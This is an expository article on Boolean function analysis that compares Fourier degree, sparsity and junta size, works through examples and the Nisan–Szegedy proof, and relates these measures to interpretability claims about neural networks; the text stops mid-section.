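# Fourier degree, Fourier sparsity and junta size: three measures of a simple function, and which of them an interpretability claim needs

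## Three ways to count how simple a function is

The analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of mathematics and theoretical computer science, studies functions of many two-valued inputs by writing them as polynomials and working out their properties from the coefficients. The inputs can be almost anything with two states. O'Donnell's 2014 textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* mentions circuit inputs, votes in a two-candidate election and the yes/no attributes that define a concept in learning theory.

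A function like this can be simple in three senses. Each of its terms may combine only a few inputs (low degree), it may have only a few terms (sparsity), or it may depend on only a few of its inputs (small junta size). The three measures are similar for some functions but differ enormously for others, and then any one of them is a poor predictor of the other two.

According to *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables* (Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks, 2018), Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* began the study of Boolean functions through their representation by polynomials. The Fourier methods took shape around the end of the 1980s. *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, Taboada's notebook, which follows Avishay Tal's 2025 course, dates Håstad's work on circuits to 1988, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm from cryptography to 1989 and a well-known test of whether a function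 is linear to 1990.

### The Fourier expansion

Suppose a function has n inputs, each coded as −1 or +1. It assigns a number to each of the 2ⁿ possible settings of those inputs. A real-valued function can output any real number, such as a model's score. A Boolean-valued function outputs only two values, written as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1. The word "Boolean" on its own is used in different ways. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), which applies this mathematics to language-model architectures, calls any real-valued function of ±1 inputs a Boolean function, so it helps to check which kind a given theorem covers.

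Every function of either kind has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs:

f(x) = Σ c(S) · χ(S)

Here S runs over all 2ⁿ subsets of the inputs, χ(S) is the product of the inputs in S (the empty product is 1), and c(S) is a real number. The sum is the Fourier expansion of f, and the numbers c(S) are its Fourier coefficients. No input needs to appear squared, because (−1)² and (+1)² are both 1. Each product χ(S) is a parity, which equals +1 if an even number of the inputs in S are −1, and −1 if an odd number are. *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube* (2008) gives this plain computational meaning as the reason computer scientists prefer these products to the many other possible sets of building blocks.

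We can construct an expansion for any function f. For each setting a of the inputs, the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 equals 1 at a and 0 at every other setting. Multiplying each product by f(a) and summing over all 2ⁿ settings gives f. The expansion is unique because the functions on n two-valued inputs form a space of dimension 2ⁿ and the 2ⁿ parities span it, so none of them is redundant.

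A quicker way to find one coefficient is to multiply f by the parity χ(S) and average over all settings. The product of two different parities is a parity of at least one input, so it is +1 on half the settings and −1 on the other half. Every term of the expansion therefore averages to zero except the one with coefficient c(S).

The same cancellation yields Parseval's identity:

mean of f(x)² = Σ c(S)²

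Squaring the expansion and taking the average proves this, because the cross terms vanish and each squared term contributes c(S)². If f outputs only −1 and +1, the average of f² is 1, so the squared coefficients sum to 1 and form a probability distribution over sets of inputs.

### The AND of two inputs

By convention, −1 usually stands for "true" and +1 for "false". This keeps the algebra simple because an ordinary bit b becomes (−1)^b. The AND of two inputs is then −1 when both inputs are −1, and +1 otherwise.

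| Setting | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both inputs false | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| only x₂ true | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| only x₁ true | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| both inputs true | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

With two inputs there are four coefficients to find, and each is an average over the four rows:

- the constant term: (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = ½
- the coefficient of x₁: (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = ½
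- the coefficient of x₂: (1 − 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = ½
- the coefficient of x₁x₂: (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −½

AND(x₁, x₂) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂. O'Donnell's textbook gives this expansion under the name "max", since AND in this coding is the larger of the two inputs. Setting x₁ = x₂ = −1 gives ½ − ½ − ½ − ½ = −1, the correct output. The constant term is always the average output, which here is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = ½. The squared coefficients are ¼ each and sum to 1, as Parseval's identity requires.

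If the outputs are instead 1 for true and 0 for false, the expansion is ¼ − ¼x₁ − ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂. The squared coefficients now sum to ¼, the fraction of settings on which the AND is true. Recoding the output this way rescales the coefficients and shifts the constant term, but it doesn't change which other products appear in the expansion.

### Degree, sparsity and junta size

The degree of a function is the number of inputs in the largest product with a nonzero coefficient. For the AND, that product is x₁x₂, so the degree is 2.

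Sparsity is the number of nonzero coefficients, including the constant term, so a lower sparsity means a sparser function. The AND of two inputs has sparsity 4, the maximum for two inputs, so by this measure no two-input function is more complicated.

An input is a relevant variable if flipping it changes the output for at least one setting of the other inputs. The junta size is the number of relevant variables, and a k-junta is a function with at most k of them. Both inputs of the AND are relevant, so its junta size is 2. Chiarelli and colleagues use an equivalent definition, in which an input is relevant if it appears in some term with a nonzero coefficient. Flipping an input reverses the sign of every term that contains it and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the output changes by twice the sum of the terms that contain it. Because expansions are unique, that sum is zero at every setting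 only if all of those terms' coefficients are zero.

A function with a small junta size also has small degree and sparsity, whatever values it outputs. If it has k relevant variables, its Fourier expansion has at most 2ᵏ products, each of at most k inputs. Bun (2022), in *Spectral Concentration and Learning*, lists the degree of a k-junta as k, but k is only the maximum. For example, the function that returns x₂ when x₁ is +1 and x₃ when x₁ is −1 has three relevant variables but degree 2. Its expansion is ½x₂ + ½x₃ + ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃.

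Unlike degree and junta size, sparsity depends on how the inputs are coded. With inputs coded as 0 and 1, where 1 means true, the AND of ten inputs is their product, a single term. In ±1 coding, its expansion uses all 1,024 parities of those inputs. Filmus (2025), in *Introduction to Boolean Analysis (ECOPRO)*, works out the general case, in which a check that m inputs all have a given value has 2ᵐ coefficients of equal size. The degree of the AND is 10 in either coding, and *Optimal Bounds on Approximation of Submodular and XOS Functions by Juntas* (2013) notes that polynomial degree is always the same for 0/1 and ±1 inputs. Because Fourier sparsity counts only parities as terms, a statement that a function has few terms is incomplete unless it specifies which products are being counted.

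All three counts are also all-or-nothing. A coefficient of one millionth adds as much to the sparsity as a coefficient of ½, and an input that matters on one setting in a billion adds as much to the junta size as one that determines the output by itself. An input's influence measures how much it matters, and is defined as the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that contain it. For a function with outputs −1 and +1, this equals the probability that flipping the input flips the output, with all settings equally likely. Half the difference between the outputs before and after the flip is ±1 when the output changes and 0 when it doesn't, so its mean square is the probability of a change. By Parseval's identity, this mean square also equals the sum of squared coefficients that defines influence.

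In the AND, x₁ appears in two terms, each with a squared coefficient of ¼, so its influence is ½. This matches the definition, because flipping x₁ changes the output only when x₂ is −1, which happens half the time. O'Donnell and Tan's lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) extend influence to real-valued functions by taking half the change in output when the variable is flipped, squaring it, and averaging over all inputs. The result is no longer a probability. In the function 3x₁, for example, x₁ has an influence of 9.

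Total influence is the sum of the influences of all the inputs. Each term's squared coefficient, c(S)², counts once for each of its |S| inputs, so the total equals Σ |S| · c(S)². For a ±1-valued function, it is the average number of inputs that would change the output if flipped alone. O'Donnell and Tan describe it as a kind of average degree. For the AND, the number of such inputs is zero at (+1, +1), one at each of the two mixed settings and two at (−1, −1), so the total influence is 1.

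An input can be relevant and still have little influence. In a majority vote of 101 people, every voter is relevant, so the junta size is 101. But a voter can change the result only if the other 100 split evenly, and by O'Donnell and Tan's formula the chance of that is about 8%. On average, only about eight voters could have changed the result alone. There is a limit to how small all the influences can be, though. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that every ±1-valued function of n inputs has an input whose influence is at least a constant times (log n)/n times the variance of the output, and Filmus gives a proof in his notes.

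### Scores and decisions

Many systems compute a score first and then turn it into a decision with a cutoff. The two functions can have quite different expansions. Let the score be x₁ + x₂ + x₃. It has degree 1, sparsity 3 and three relevant variables. Now let the decision be the sign of that score, which is a majority vote of three. Its expansion, in O'Donnell's textbook again, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

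with degree 3 and sparsity 4. The relevant variables are the same three as before, but the cutoff has created an interaction, meaning a term that contains two or more inputs. (The order of an interaction is the number of inputs in it, so this one has order 3.) Somebody who lists the interactions behind the decision will find one, and somebody who lists the interactions behind the score will find none. Both are right about the function they looked at.

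Restricting f to two output values also heavily constrains its coefficients. If f outputs only −1 and +1, then f(x)² equals 1 at every setting, which is much stronger than Parseval's statement about the average. Every term except the constant must therefore cancel when the expansion is squared. In the square of the AND, for example, the constant times x₁ contributes +½x₁, and x₂ times x₁x₂ contributes −½x₁. Changing a single coefficient from 0.5 to 0.6 breaks the cancellation. The new function is still a valid score, but its outputs are no longer all −1 or +1.

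This is why theorems about decisions need not carry over to scores. Nisan and Szegedy proved in 1994 that a Boolean-valued function of degree d has at most d · 2ᵈ⁻¹ relevant variables, however many inputs it has. The theorem doesn't apply to a sum of a million inputs, which has degree 1 and a million relevant variables, because a sum isn't Boolean-valued.

### Enumeration claims about neural networks

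An enumeration claim about a neural network is a claim to have listed all the features, or all the interactions, on which one of its behaviours depends. A feature is a direction or unit inside the network that researchers read as standing for one property of the input, such as a mention of a particular person. In the terms above, the features are the n two-valued inputs, each present or absent, and the behaviour is the output, such as the score the model gives to a certain next word or its decision whether to refuse a request. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) see enumerating every feature as a promising route to confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive, since it would allow statements about the whole network and not only the parts somebody had examined. They add that "there is no deception feature" is the wrong statement to aim for, because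 a model that represents the world will need to represent deception too. A better one might be that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, the connected groups of features that carry out a computation.

The first of those statements requires only a list of features, but the second requires a list of the terms in the Fourier expansion, because the terms show what the features do together.

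Treating features as two-valued inputs is a simplification. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features take any value between 0 and 1, and a feature's "sparsity" is the probability that it is zero, which is unrelated to the number of Fourier coefficients. The influence averages above also weight all settings equally, so each feature is present half the time, whereas Elhage and colleagues presume that a person of modest fame turns up in well under one in a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). An influence computed from equal weights may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary text. Degree, Fourier sparsity and junta size don't depend on how common each setting is, as long as every combination of features can occur, because the expansion has to match the function at every setting.

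Whether an enumeration claim holds, and whether anyone can check it, depends on which of the three counts is small. With 1,000 features there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible terms, far too many to check one by one. A junta size of ten would cut the features to ten and the possible terms to 1,024. A sparsity of ten would mean that only ten terms have nonzero coefficients, but we still wouldn't know which of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ they are. A degree of at most 2 would leave 500,501 possible terms, which a computer can check, though for a real-valued score all of them might have nonzero coefficients.

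## Worked examples: the three counts come apart for real-valued functions

Three inequalities connect degree, sparsity and junta size for every real-valued function of two-valued inputs, and each has a short proof.

- A function with k relevant variables has degree at most k and sparsity at most 2ᵏ, as noted earlier, because no other input appears in its terms.
- A function of degree d on n inputs has sparsity at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d), where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. This sum counts all the products of at most d inputs.
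- A function with s terms and degree at most d has at most s · d relevant variables. Every relevant variable appears in some term, and s terms of at most d inputs each have room for only s · d.

A function with few Fourier terms and low degree depends on only a few inputs. Neither condition is enough alone, because the number of available low-degree terms grows with n, and a single high-degree term can contain every input.

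*An upper bound on the number of relevant variables* (Valyuzhenich, 2026) gives an equivalent definition of a function's degree as the smallest t for which the function is a sum of t-juntas. A function of degree 2 is thus a sum of pieces that each depend on at most two inputs, with no limit on the number of pieces.

### Four functions of 1,000 inputs

With inputs coded as −1 and +1, the counts for four simple functions are:

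| Function | Degree | Sparsity | Junta size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all inputs | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Parity of all inputs | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Sum of all pairwise products | 2 | 499,500 | 1,000 |
| AND of ten of the inputs | 10 | 1,024 | 10 |

The sum and the parity both reach the limit of s · d relevant variables. The limit is very loose for the other two functions, at 999,000 variables for the pairwise products and 10,240 for the AND.

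Suppose somebody tries to list the terms of each function. For the sum, the list has 1,000 entries and no interactions. If they already know that the degree is 1, they can easily compile it with 1,001 evaluations, first with every input at +1 and then with the inputs flipped one at a time. But they can't shorten the list without losing accuracy, because flipping any input changes the output by 2.

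The parity of 1,000 inputs has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient, which is very hard to find by working upwards from small products. Checking every product of at most three inputs means computing 166,667,501 coefficients, all exactly zero, and the coefficients are still zero for every product of up to 999 inputs. Flipping any single input always reverses the output, so every input matters.

The sum of pairwise products has 499,500 interactions and no single-input terms, so the average effect of each of the 1,000 inputs is zero. The function also has a much shorter description. If T is the sum of the inputs, then T² contains each pairwise product twice plus 1,000 squares that all equal 1, so the function is (T² − 1,000)/2. A function with a huge number of interactions can still be easy to understand if somebody finds the right intermediate quantity, such as T.

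The AND of ten inputs has a constant term, ten single-input terms and 1,013 interactions among them. If its outputs are −1 and +1, the constant is 511/512 and every other coefficient is 1/512 in size. Someone who ignored coefficients smaller than 0.01 in size would keep only the constant and conclude that the function has no relevant variables. The constant's sign matches the output for 1,023 of the 1,024 input settings, but not for the one the AND detects, where all ten inputs are true.

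If the sum and the pairwise products were Boolean-valued, Nisan and Szegedy's limit would allow them at most one and four relevant variables respectively. The parity and the AND are already Boolean-valued, so restricting the outputs to Boolean values doesn't make low sparsity imply low degree or a small junta size, though having few coefficients does constrain a Boolean-valued function in other ways.

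Keeping the outputs within a fixed range doesn't change the counts either. The average of the 1,000 inputs always lies between −1 and +1, but it still has degree 1 and 1,000 relevant variables. However, *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024) gives a theorem that a bounded function of low degree is close to a junta in mean square. For the average, this junta can be the constant 0, since the mean square of the average is 1/1,000.

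### The same functions with 0/1 inputs

The AND of ten inputs, as noted earlier, needs only one term if we write the inputs as 0 and 1. In that coding every product of inputs is an AND, and every real-valued function has exactly one expansion as a weighted sum of these ANDs:

f = Σ F(S) · AND(S)

This is the Möbius expansion. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, define sparsity and degree from its coefficients F(S), just as the Fourier versions use c(S). Mande, Sanyal and Sherif (2021), in *One-way communication complexity and non-adaptive decision trees*, set out both expansions and give the formula for a Möbius coefficient:

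F(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here f(T) is the output when the inputs in T are 1 and all the others are 0. For a pair of inputs, the formula takes the output with both on, subtracts the two outputs with only one on, and adds the output with neither on. All the other inputs stay at 0, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages over all 2ⁿ settings of the inputs.

A small example from Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases*, makes the difference concrete. A shopper values a tablet at 2, a laptop at 2 and a tablet pen at 1. The tablet and laptop partly replace each other, so the two together are still worth only 2. The tablet and pen work well together and are worth 4. The laptop and pen are worth 3, and all three items are worth 4. Writing t, l and p for the items in 0/1 coding, the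 formula gives

value = 2t + 2l + p − 2tl + tp

In ±1 coding, with −1 for an item in the basket, the same function is

value = 2.25 − 0.75t − 0.5l − 0.75p − 0.5tl + 0.25tp

Both expansions have degree 2 and the same two interactions, but their coefficients measure different things. The coefficient 2 of t in the Möbius expansion is the value the tablet adds to an empty basket. The −0.75 in the Fourier expansion means that adding the tablet raises the value by 1.5, averaged over all baskets without it.

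To convert between the codings, replace each 0/1 input b by (1 − x)/2, or each ±1 input x by 1 − 2b. This turns the AND of k inputs into a product of k factors (1 − x)/2, which multiplies out to 2ᵏ parities. The parity of k inputs goes the other way. It is a single product in ±1 coding, and in 0/1 coding it becomes a product of k factors 1 − 2b, which multiplies out to 2ᵏ ANDs. With three inputs, the parity is

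1 − 2b₁ − 2b₂ − 2b₃ + 4b₁b₂ + 4b₁b₃ + 4b₂b₃ − 8b₁b₂b₃

The conversion changes only how we write the inputs, so each row below describes one function:

| Function | Terms in ±1 coding | Terms in 0/1 coding |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 1,000 ±1 inputs | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Parity of 1,000 inputs | 1 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Sum of all pairwise products of ±1 inputs | 499,500 | 500,501 |
| AND of ten inputs | 1,024 | 1 |
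| OR of ten inputs | 1,024 | 1,023 |

Rewriting the pairwise products in 0/1 coding adds 1,000 single-input terms, each with coefficient −1,998. The coefficient is the change in output from turning on one input when all the others are off, which reverses the sign of 999 products. From other starting points, turning on the same input raises the output. These changes cancel on average, so the input's average effect is zero, as the ±1 coding shows.

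The conversion also shows why degree is the same in both codings. It replaces a product of inputs with a sum of products over subsets of those inputs, so it never creates a larger product. The largest products can't cancel, because no other term contributes to them. Junta size is also the same, because it depends only on whether flipping each input can change the output. Basu, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2018), in *Polynomials that Sign Represent Parity and Descartes' Rule of Signs*, note that the minimum degree is the same for any two distinct input values, while the minimum sparsity can vary greatly.

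Low degree limits how much the sparsity can vary. A term with at most d inputs turns into at most 2ᵈ terms, so the two sparsities differ by a factor of at most 2ᵈ. At degree 2, the maximum factor is 4. The very large gaps in the table are possible only with high-degree terms.

Asking only for the right sign, which is all a decision needs, doesn't shorten the 0/1 expansion of parity. Minsky and Papert proved in 1968 that a polynomial in n 0/1 inputs that is positive when parity is +1 and negative when it is −1 needs at least 2ⁿ terms. Basu and colleagues give a proof by induction. Since b² = b for a 0/1 input, we can assume that no input appears squared. With one input, the polynomial is ab + c, where c must be positive and a + c negative, so neither a nor c is zero. With n inputs, we can write it as bₙQ₁ + Q₀, where Q₀ and Q₁ use only the other n − 1 inputs. Setting bₙ to 0 shows that Q₀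 has the sign of the parity of those inputs. Q₁ is the polynomial's value at bₙ = 1 minus its value at bₙ = 0, so it always has the opposite sign. By induction, Q₀ and Q₁ have 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms each, and these can't cancel because bₙ multiplies only the terms from Q₁.

Even within 0/1 coding, the number of terms depends on which state we call 1. Beniamini (2022) points out in *Algebraic Representations of Unique Bipartite Perfect Matching* that exchanging 0 and 1 in the inputs and output turns the AND of n inputs, which has one term, into the OR, which has 2ⁿ − 1. In the Fourier expansion, the same exchange changes only the signs of coefficients. If 1 stands for "absent", the OR has only two terms, because it is 1 minus the AND of all the absences. Wendler and colleagues found that some functions from a task about placing facilities in water networks have few terms in this absence-based expansion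 but many in the Fourier expansion. For bidders' preferences in an auction, the absence-based expansion needed about half as many terms as the Fourier expansion.

### Reading a claim of "few interactions"

A count of interactions leaves out the single-input terms. The sum of 1,000 inputs has no interactions in either coding, but it depends on all 1,000 inputs. So a correct report that a model's score contains no interactions doesn't limit how many features affect it. Counting the single-input terms too isn't enough unless we also know how many inputs each term contains, since one interaction could contain every input. A function with 50 terms in total, each containing at most three inputs, depends on at most 150 inputs.

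Published counts also depend on which expansion was used. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning to Understand* that a few thousand Möbius coefficients were enough to reproduce the outputs of three machine-learning models almost exactly, on problems with about 20 inputs and therefore about a million possible terms. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports only a few large Harsanyi interactions, which are Möbius coefficients under another name. Both papers count ANDs of inputs being present, so their results don't establish that the same models have few Fourier interactions. A single AND of ten words is one Möbius interaction but 1,013 Fourier interactions. Kang and colleagues also found that low-order terms accounted for most of the fit, which makes a gap that large less likely for their models.

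"Few" usually means few above some cutoff, and the same cutoff can give different results in the Möbius and Fourier expansions. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) works out the general conversion from Möbius to Fourier coefficients. Under this conversion, an AND of ten inputs with coefficient 1 becomes 1,024 parities with coefficients of magnitude 1/1,024. A cutoff of 0.01 would keep the AND but drop every parity.

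Dropping a term also affects the error differently in the two expansions. In the Fourier expansion, the mean squared error is exactly the sum of the squared coefficients dropped, by Parseval's identity. This doesn't hold for the Möbius expansion, because its ANDs overlap. With all settings equally likely, dropping a single input with coefficient 1 gives a mean squared error of ½, while dropping a ten-input AND with coefficient 1 gives 1/1,024. Keeping the terms with the largest Möbius coefficients therefore doesn't necessarily give the best short approximation to the function.

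Some methods allow ORs as well as ANDs. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) obtained a sparser list this way than with the original AND-only interactions on the same networks. But allowing both gives about 2 · 2ⁿ possible terms to explain 2ⁿ outputs, so many different lists reproduce the same function. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) describes choosing among them by minimising a penalty that favours sparse lists, so the chosen list is short partly because the method searches for a short one. A short list can still be evidence of structure in the network, because most functions have no short exact list even with both kinds of term. A fair test compares its length with that of the lists the same search finds for functions without that structure.

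## The proof that a low-degree Boolean function depends on few variables

Nisan and Szegedy (1994), in *On the Degree of Boolean Functions as Real Polynomials*, proved the limit mentioned earlier, that a Boolean-valued function of degree d has at most d · 2ᵈ⁻¹ relevant variables. It grows quickly with the degree:

| Degree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on relevant variables | 1 | 4 | 12 | 32 | 80 | 5,120 |

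Nisan and Szegedy state the result as a lower bound on degree. A Boolean function that depends on n variables has degree at least log₂ n, minus a correction of order log log n. For example, a function that depends on a million variables must have degree at least 17, because a function of degree 16 can depend on at most 524,288.

A limit on the number of variables also limits the number of terms. A Boolean function of degree 3 has at most 12 relevant variables, which form only 299 products of at most three variables, counting the constant. The sparsity is therefore at most 299, a crude limit that doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

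The proof is short and uses only Parseval's identity and an induction. Following every step is useful because exactly one of them fails for the scaled-down sum at the end of this section.

### Degree 1

Here the limit is one relevant variable, so the only possible functions are the constants, the single inputs and their negations. Ihringer (2025), in *A Survey of Cameron-Liebler Sets and Low Degree Boolean Functions*, gives a direct argument with inputs and outputs coded as 0 and 1. Write the function as

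f = c + c₁b₁ + … + cₙbₙ

With every input at 0, the output is c, so c is 0 or 1. If c is 1, we can study 1 − f instead, so we can assume c = 0. Turning on input i alone gives the output cᵢ, so each cᵢ is also 0 or 1. Turning on inputs i and j together gives cᵢ + cⱼ, which can't be 2. So at most one coefficient is 1, and f is either 0 or a single input.

Another proof uses ±1 coding and, unlike the previous one, generalises. Flipping xᵢ changes the output of a degree-1 function by 2|cᵢ|, whatever the other inputs are. The outputs are −1 and +1, so the change must be 0 or 2, and cᵢ must be 0, −1 or +1. By Parseval's identity, the squared coefficients sum to 1, so only one coefficient can be nonzero.

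For higher degrees the total available is d instead of 1, and each relevant variable takes at least 2¹⁻ᵈ of it.

### The total influence is at most d

Total influence is the sum of |S| · c(S)² over all terms. In a function of degree d, every term has |S| ≤ d, so the total influence is at most d times the sum of the squared coefficients. For a function with outputs −1 and +1, that sum is 1, so the total influence is at most d.

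A bound on total influence doesn't by itself limit the number of relevant variables. A total influence of 2 could consist of a million influences of two millionths each. To finish the proof, we must show that a low-degree function can't have relevant variables with tiny influences.

### The effect of one flip

Take a relevant variable xᵢ, and let D be half the difference between the output with xᵢ = +1 and the output with xᵢ = −1. D is a function of the other inputs. Terms without xᵢ cancel in the subtraction, and each term with xᵢ stays but loses that factor. For the majority vote of three, whose expansion is ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃, the difference for x₁ is

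D = ½ − ½x₂x₃

This is 1 when the other two voters disagree and 0 when they agree, as it should be.

Every remaining term no longer contains xᵢ, so D has degree at most d − 1. Because xᵢ is relevant, D is nonzero for at least one setting of the inputs. The influence of xᵢ is the mean of D², so we need to know how often a low-degree polynomial can be zero.

### A low-degree polynomial can't be zero too often

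**Lemma.** Let p be a polynomial of degree at most e in inputs that are −1 or +1, with no input squared. If p is nonzero at some setting of the inputs, then it is nonzero on at least a 2⁻ᵉ share of the settings.

Nisan and Szegedy attribute the lemma to Schwartz and prove it by induction on the number of inputs.

With one input, p = a + bx. If b is 0, p is a nonzero constant, so it is never zero. If b isn't 0, the degree is 1 and p can be zero at only one of the two settings, so it is nonzero on at least half of them, as the lemma requires.

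Now suppose that the lemma holds for m − 1 inputs, and let p have m inputs. Separate the terms that contain the last input from those that don't:

p = xₘ · g + h

Neither g nor h contains xₘ. The degree of g is at most e − 1, because each of its terms has lost the factor xₘ, and the degree of h is at most e. The polynomial p equals h + g on the half of the settings where xₘ = +1, and h − g on the half where xₘ = −1. There are three cases.

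- Neither h + g nor h − g is zero everywhere. Both have degree at most e and only m − 1 inputs, so each is nonzero on at least a 2⁻ᵉ share of its half. Together they give a 2⁻ᵉ share of the whole.
- h + g is zero everywhere. Then h = −g, and p = (xₘ − 1) · g. This is zero on the whole half where xₘ = +1, but on the other half it equals −2g. Because g has degree at most e − 1, it is nonzero on at least a 2¹⁻ᵉ share of that half, which is a 2⁻ᵉ share of the whole.
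- h − g is zero everywhere. The same argument works with the two halves exchanged.

(If h + g and h − g were both zero everywhere, g and h would be too, and so would p.) In the second case, we lose half of the settings, but the degree drops by one, which exactly makes up for the loss.

The lemma's bound does not depend on the number of inputs. A nonzero polynomial of degree 3 in a million inputs is nonzero on at least an eighth of the input settings. The product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃) is nonzero on exactly an eighth, so the bound can't be improved.

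The lemma holds for polynomials with any real coefficients, but it only bounds how often p is nonzero, not how far p is from zero.

### Finishing the proof

D has degree at most d − 1, so by the lemma it is nonzero on at least a 2¹⁻ᵈ share of the settings. The outputs of f are −1 and +1, so D, which is half the difference between two outputs, can only be −1, 0 or 1. This means D² is 1 wherever D is nonzero, and the influence of xᵢ is the share of settings on which D is nonzero. So every relevant variable has an influence of at least 2¹⁻ᵈ.

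If there are k relevant variables, their influences add up to at least k · 2¹⁻ᵈ. They also add up to at most d. So

k · 2¹⁻ᵈ ≤ d, which gives k ≤ d · 2ᵈ⁻¹

The proof printed in 1994 is slightly looser because Nisan and Szegedy apply the lemma with degree d instead of d − 1, which gives d · 2ᵈ. The extra factor of two makes no difference to the theorem as they state it. Wellens (2019), in *A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables*, sketches the argument with d − 1 and, like Chiarelli and colleagues, credits the smaller bound, d · 2ᵈ⁻¹, to Nisan and Szegedy. Both later papers also improve the bound to a constant times 2ᵈ.

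Wellens also gives a minimum influence for each variable based on the terms that contain it. If the largest term containing xᵢ has j inputs, the influence of xᵢ is at least 2¹⁻ʲ. A variable that appears only in small terms therefore has a large influence, even if other variables give the function a high degree.

The minimum influence is also useful outside the proof. In a Boolean-valued function of degree 3, flipping any relevant variable changes the output on at least a quarter of the settings, so the chance of seeing no change at 50 random settings is less than one in a million. The degree must be at least 31 before a relevant variable can affect the output on only one setting in a billion.

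The proof's averages weight all settings equally, but only as a way of counting. The limit on the number of variables therefore covers rare features as well as common ones, as long as every combination of features can occur.

### A function that reaches the limit

The two halves of the proof can each be wasteful, as these examples show:

| Function | Degree | Total influence | Influence of each input | Minimum influence (2¹⁻ᵈ) | Relevant variables | Limit |
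|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten inputs | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1/512 | 10 | 5,120 |
| AND of ten inputs | 10 | 0.02 | 1/512 | 1/512 | 10 | 5,120 |
| Majority of three | 3 | 1.5 | ½ | ¼ | 3 | 12 |
| ½(s + t)x + ½(s − t)y | 2 | 2 | ½ | ½ | 4 | 4 |

The parity has the largest total influence its degree allows, but each input has 512 times the minimum influence. The AND's inputs all have the minimum influence, but their total is far below the maximum of 10. A function reaches the limit only if its total influence is the largest its degree allows and every input has the minimum influence. The function of four variables in the last row meets both conditions.

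At first sight it isn't obvious that this function is Boolean-valued. But one of s + t and s − t is always zero, and the other is −2 or +2:

| s | t | Output |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | x |
| −1 | −1 | −x |
| +1 | −1 | y |
| −1 | +1 | −y |

So s and t select either x or y, and s also determines whether to reverse its sign. Multiplying out gives the Fourier expansion:

½sx + ½tx + ½sy − ½ty

The four coefficients each have size ½, so their squares sum to 1. Every term has exactly two inputs, so the total influence is 2, which equals the upper bound from the first half of the proof.

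For the second half, we need the differences. Each variable appears in two terms, and removing it from them gives:

- for x: ½(s + t)
- for y: ½(s − t)
- for s: ½(x + y)
- for t: ½(x − y)

All four derivatives have degree 1. By the lemma, a nonzero polynomial of degree 1 is zero on at most half of the settings, and each of these is zero on exactly half. Each variable therefore has influence ½, the lowest possible for a relevant variable when the function has degree 2. The four influences add up to 2. A fifth relevant variable would bring the total to at least 2.5, but the total influence cannot exceed the degree.

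Ihringer gives the same function in 0/1 notation and notes that the theorem's bound is tight for degree 2. The minus sign in the last term keeps the function Boolean. With a plus sign, the expansion would factor into ½(s + t)(x + y), which takes the values −2, 0 and 2.

### The same bound from cryptography

Tarannikov, Korolev and Botev found the bound independently in *Autocorrelation Coefficients and Correlation Immunity of Boolean Functions* (2001), while studying functions for stream ciphers. A cipher designer wants someone who knows a few input bits to learn nothing about the output bit. A function is called m-resilient if it still gives each of its two outputs equally often after we fix any m of its inputs to any values.

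Their theorem applies to (n − k)-resilient functions of n inputs, with k at least 2, for which flipping any one input changes the output at some settings of the inputs but not all. For these functions, n is at most (k − 1) · 2ᵏ⁻². The previous best bound, by Tarannikov and Kirienko, was (k − 1) · 4ᵏ⁻². For k = 5, the new bound is 32 inputs, down from 256.

We can turn this into a theorem about low degree by multiplying the function by the parity of all n inputs. An (n − k)-resilient function has no terms with n − k inputs or fewer. Because each input squared is 1, the multiplication replaces each term's product with the product of the inputs it didn't contain, and there are at most k − 1 of those. The new function still has outputs −1 and +1, and its degree is at most k − 1. Flipping an input changes the new function exactly where it left the old one unchanged, so every input is relevant.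 If we write d for k − 1, the limit becomes d · 2ᵈ⁻¹.

The proofs also match. Tarannikov and colleagues build a table with a column for each input. Each row is a string of zeros and ones that marks which inputs are in one term of the original function, and the row is repeated in proportion to that term's squared coefficient. They count the zeros by row and by column. Each row has at most k − 1 zeros, which corresponds to the limit on total influence, and zeros make up at least a certain share of each column, which corresponds to the minimum influence. The minimum share comes from a counterpart of Schwartz's lemma for polynomials in arithmetic modulo 2, where a function's degree can differ from its Fourier degree.

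### Where the proof needs two-valued outputs

The proof fails at the first step for the sum x₁ + … + xₙ, which Bun also uses as an example. The squared coefficients add up to n instead of 1, so the total influence is n even though the degree is 1.

We can repair that step by dividing the sum by √n:

f = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/√n

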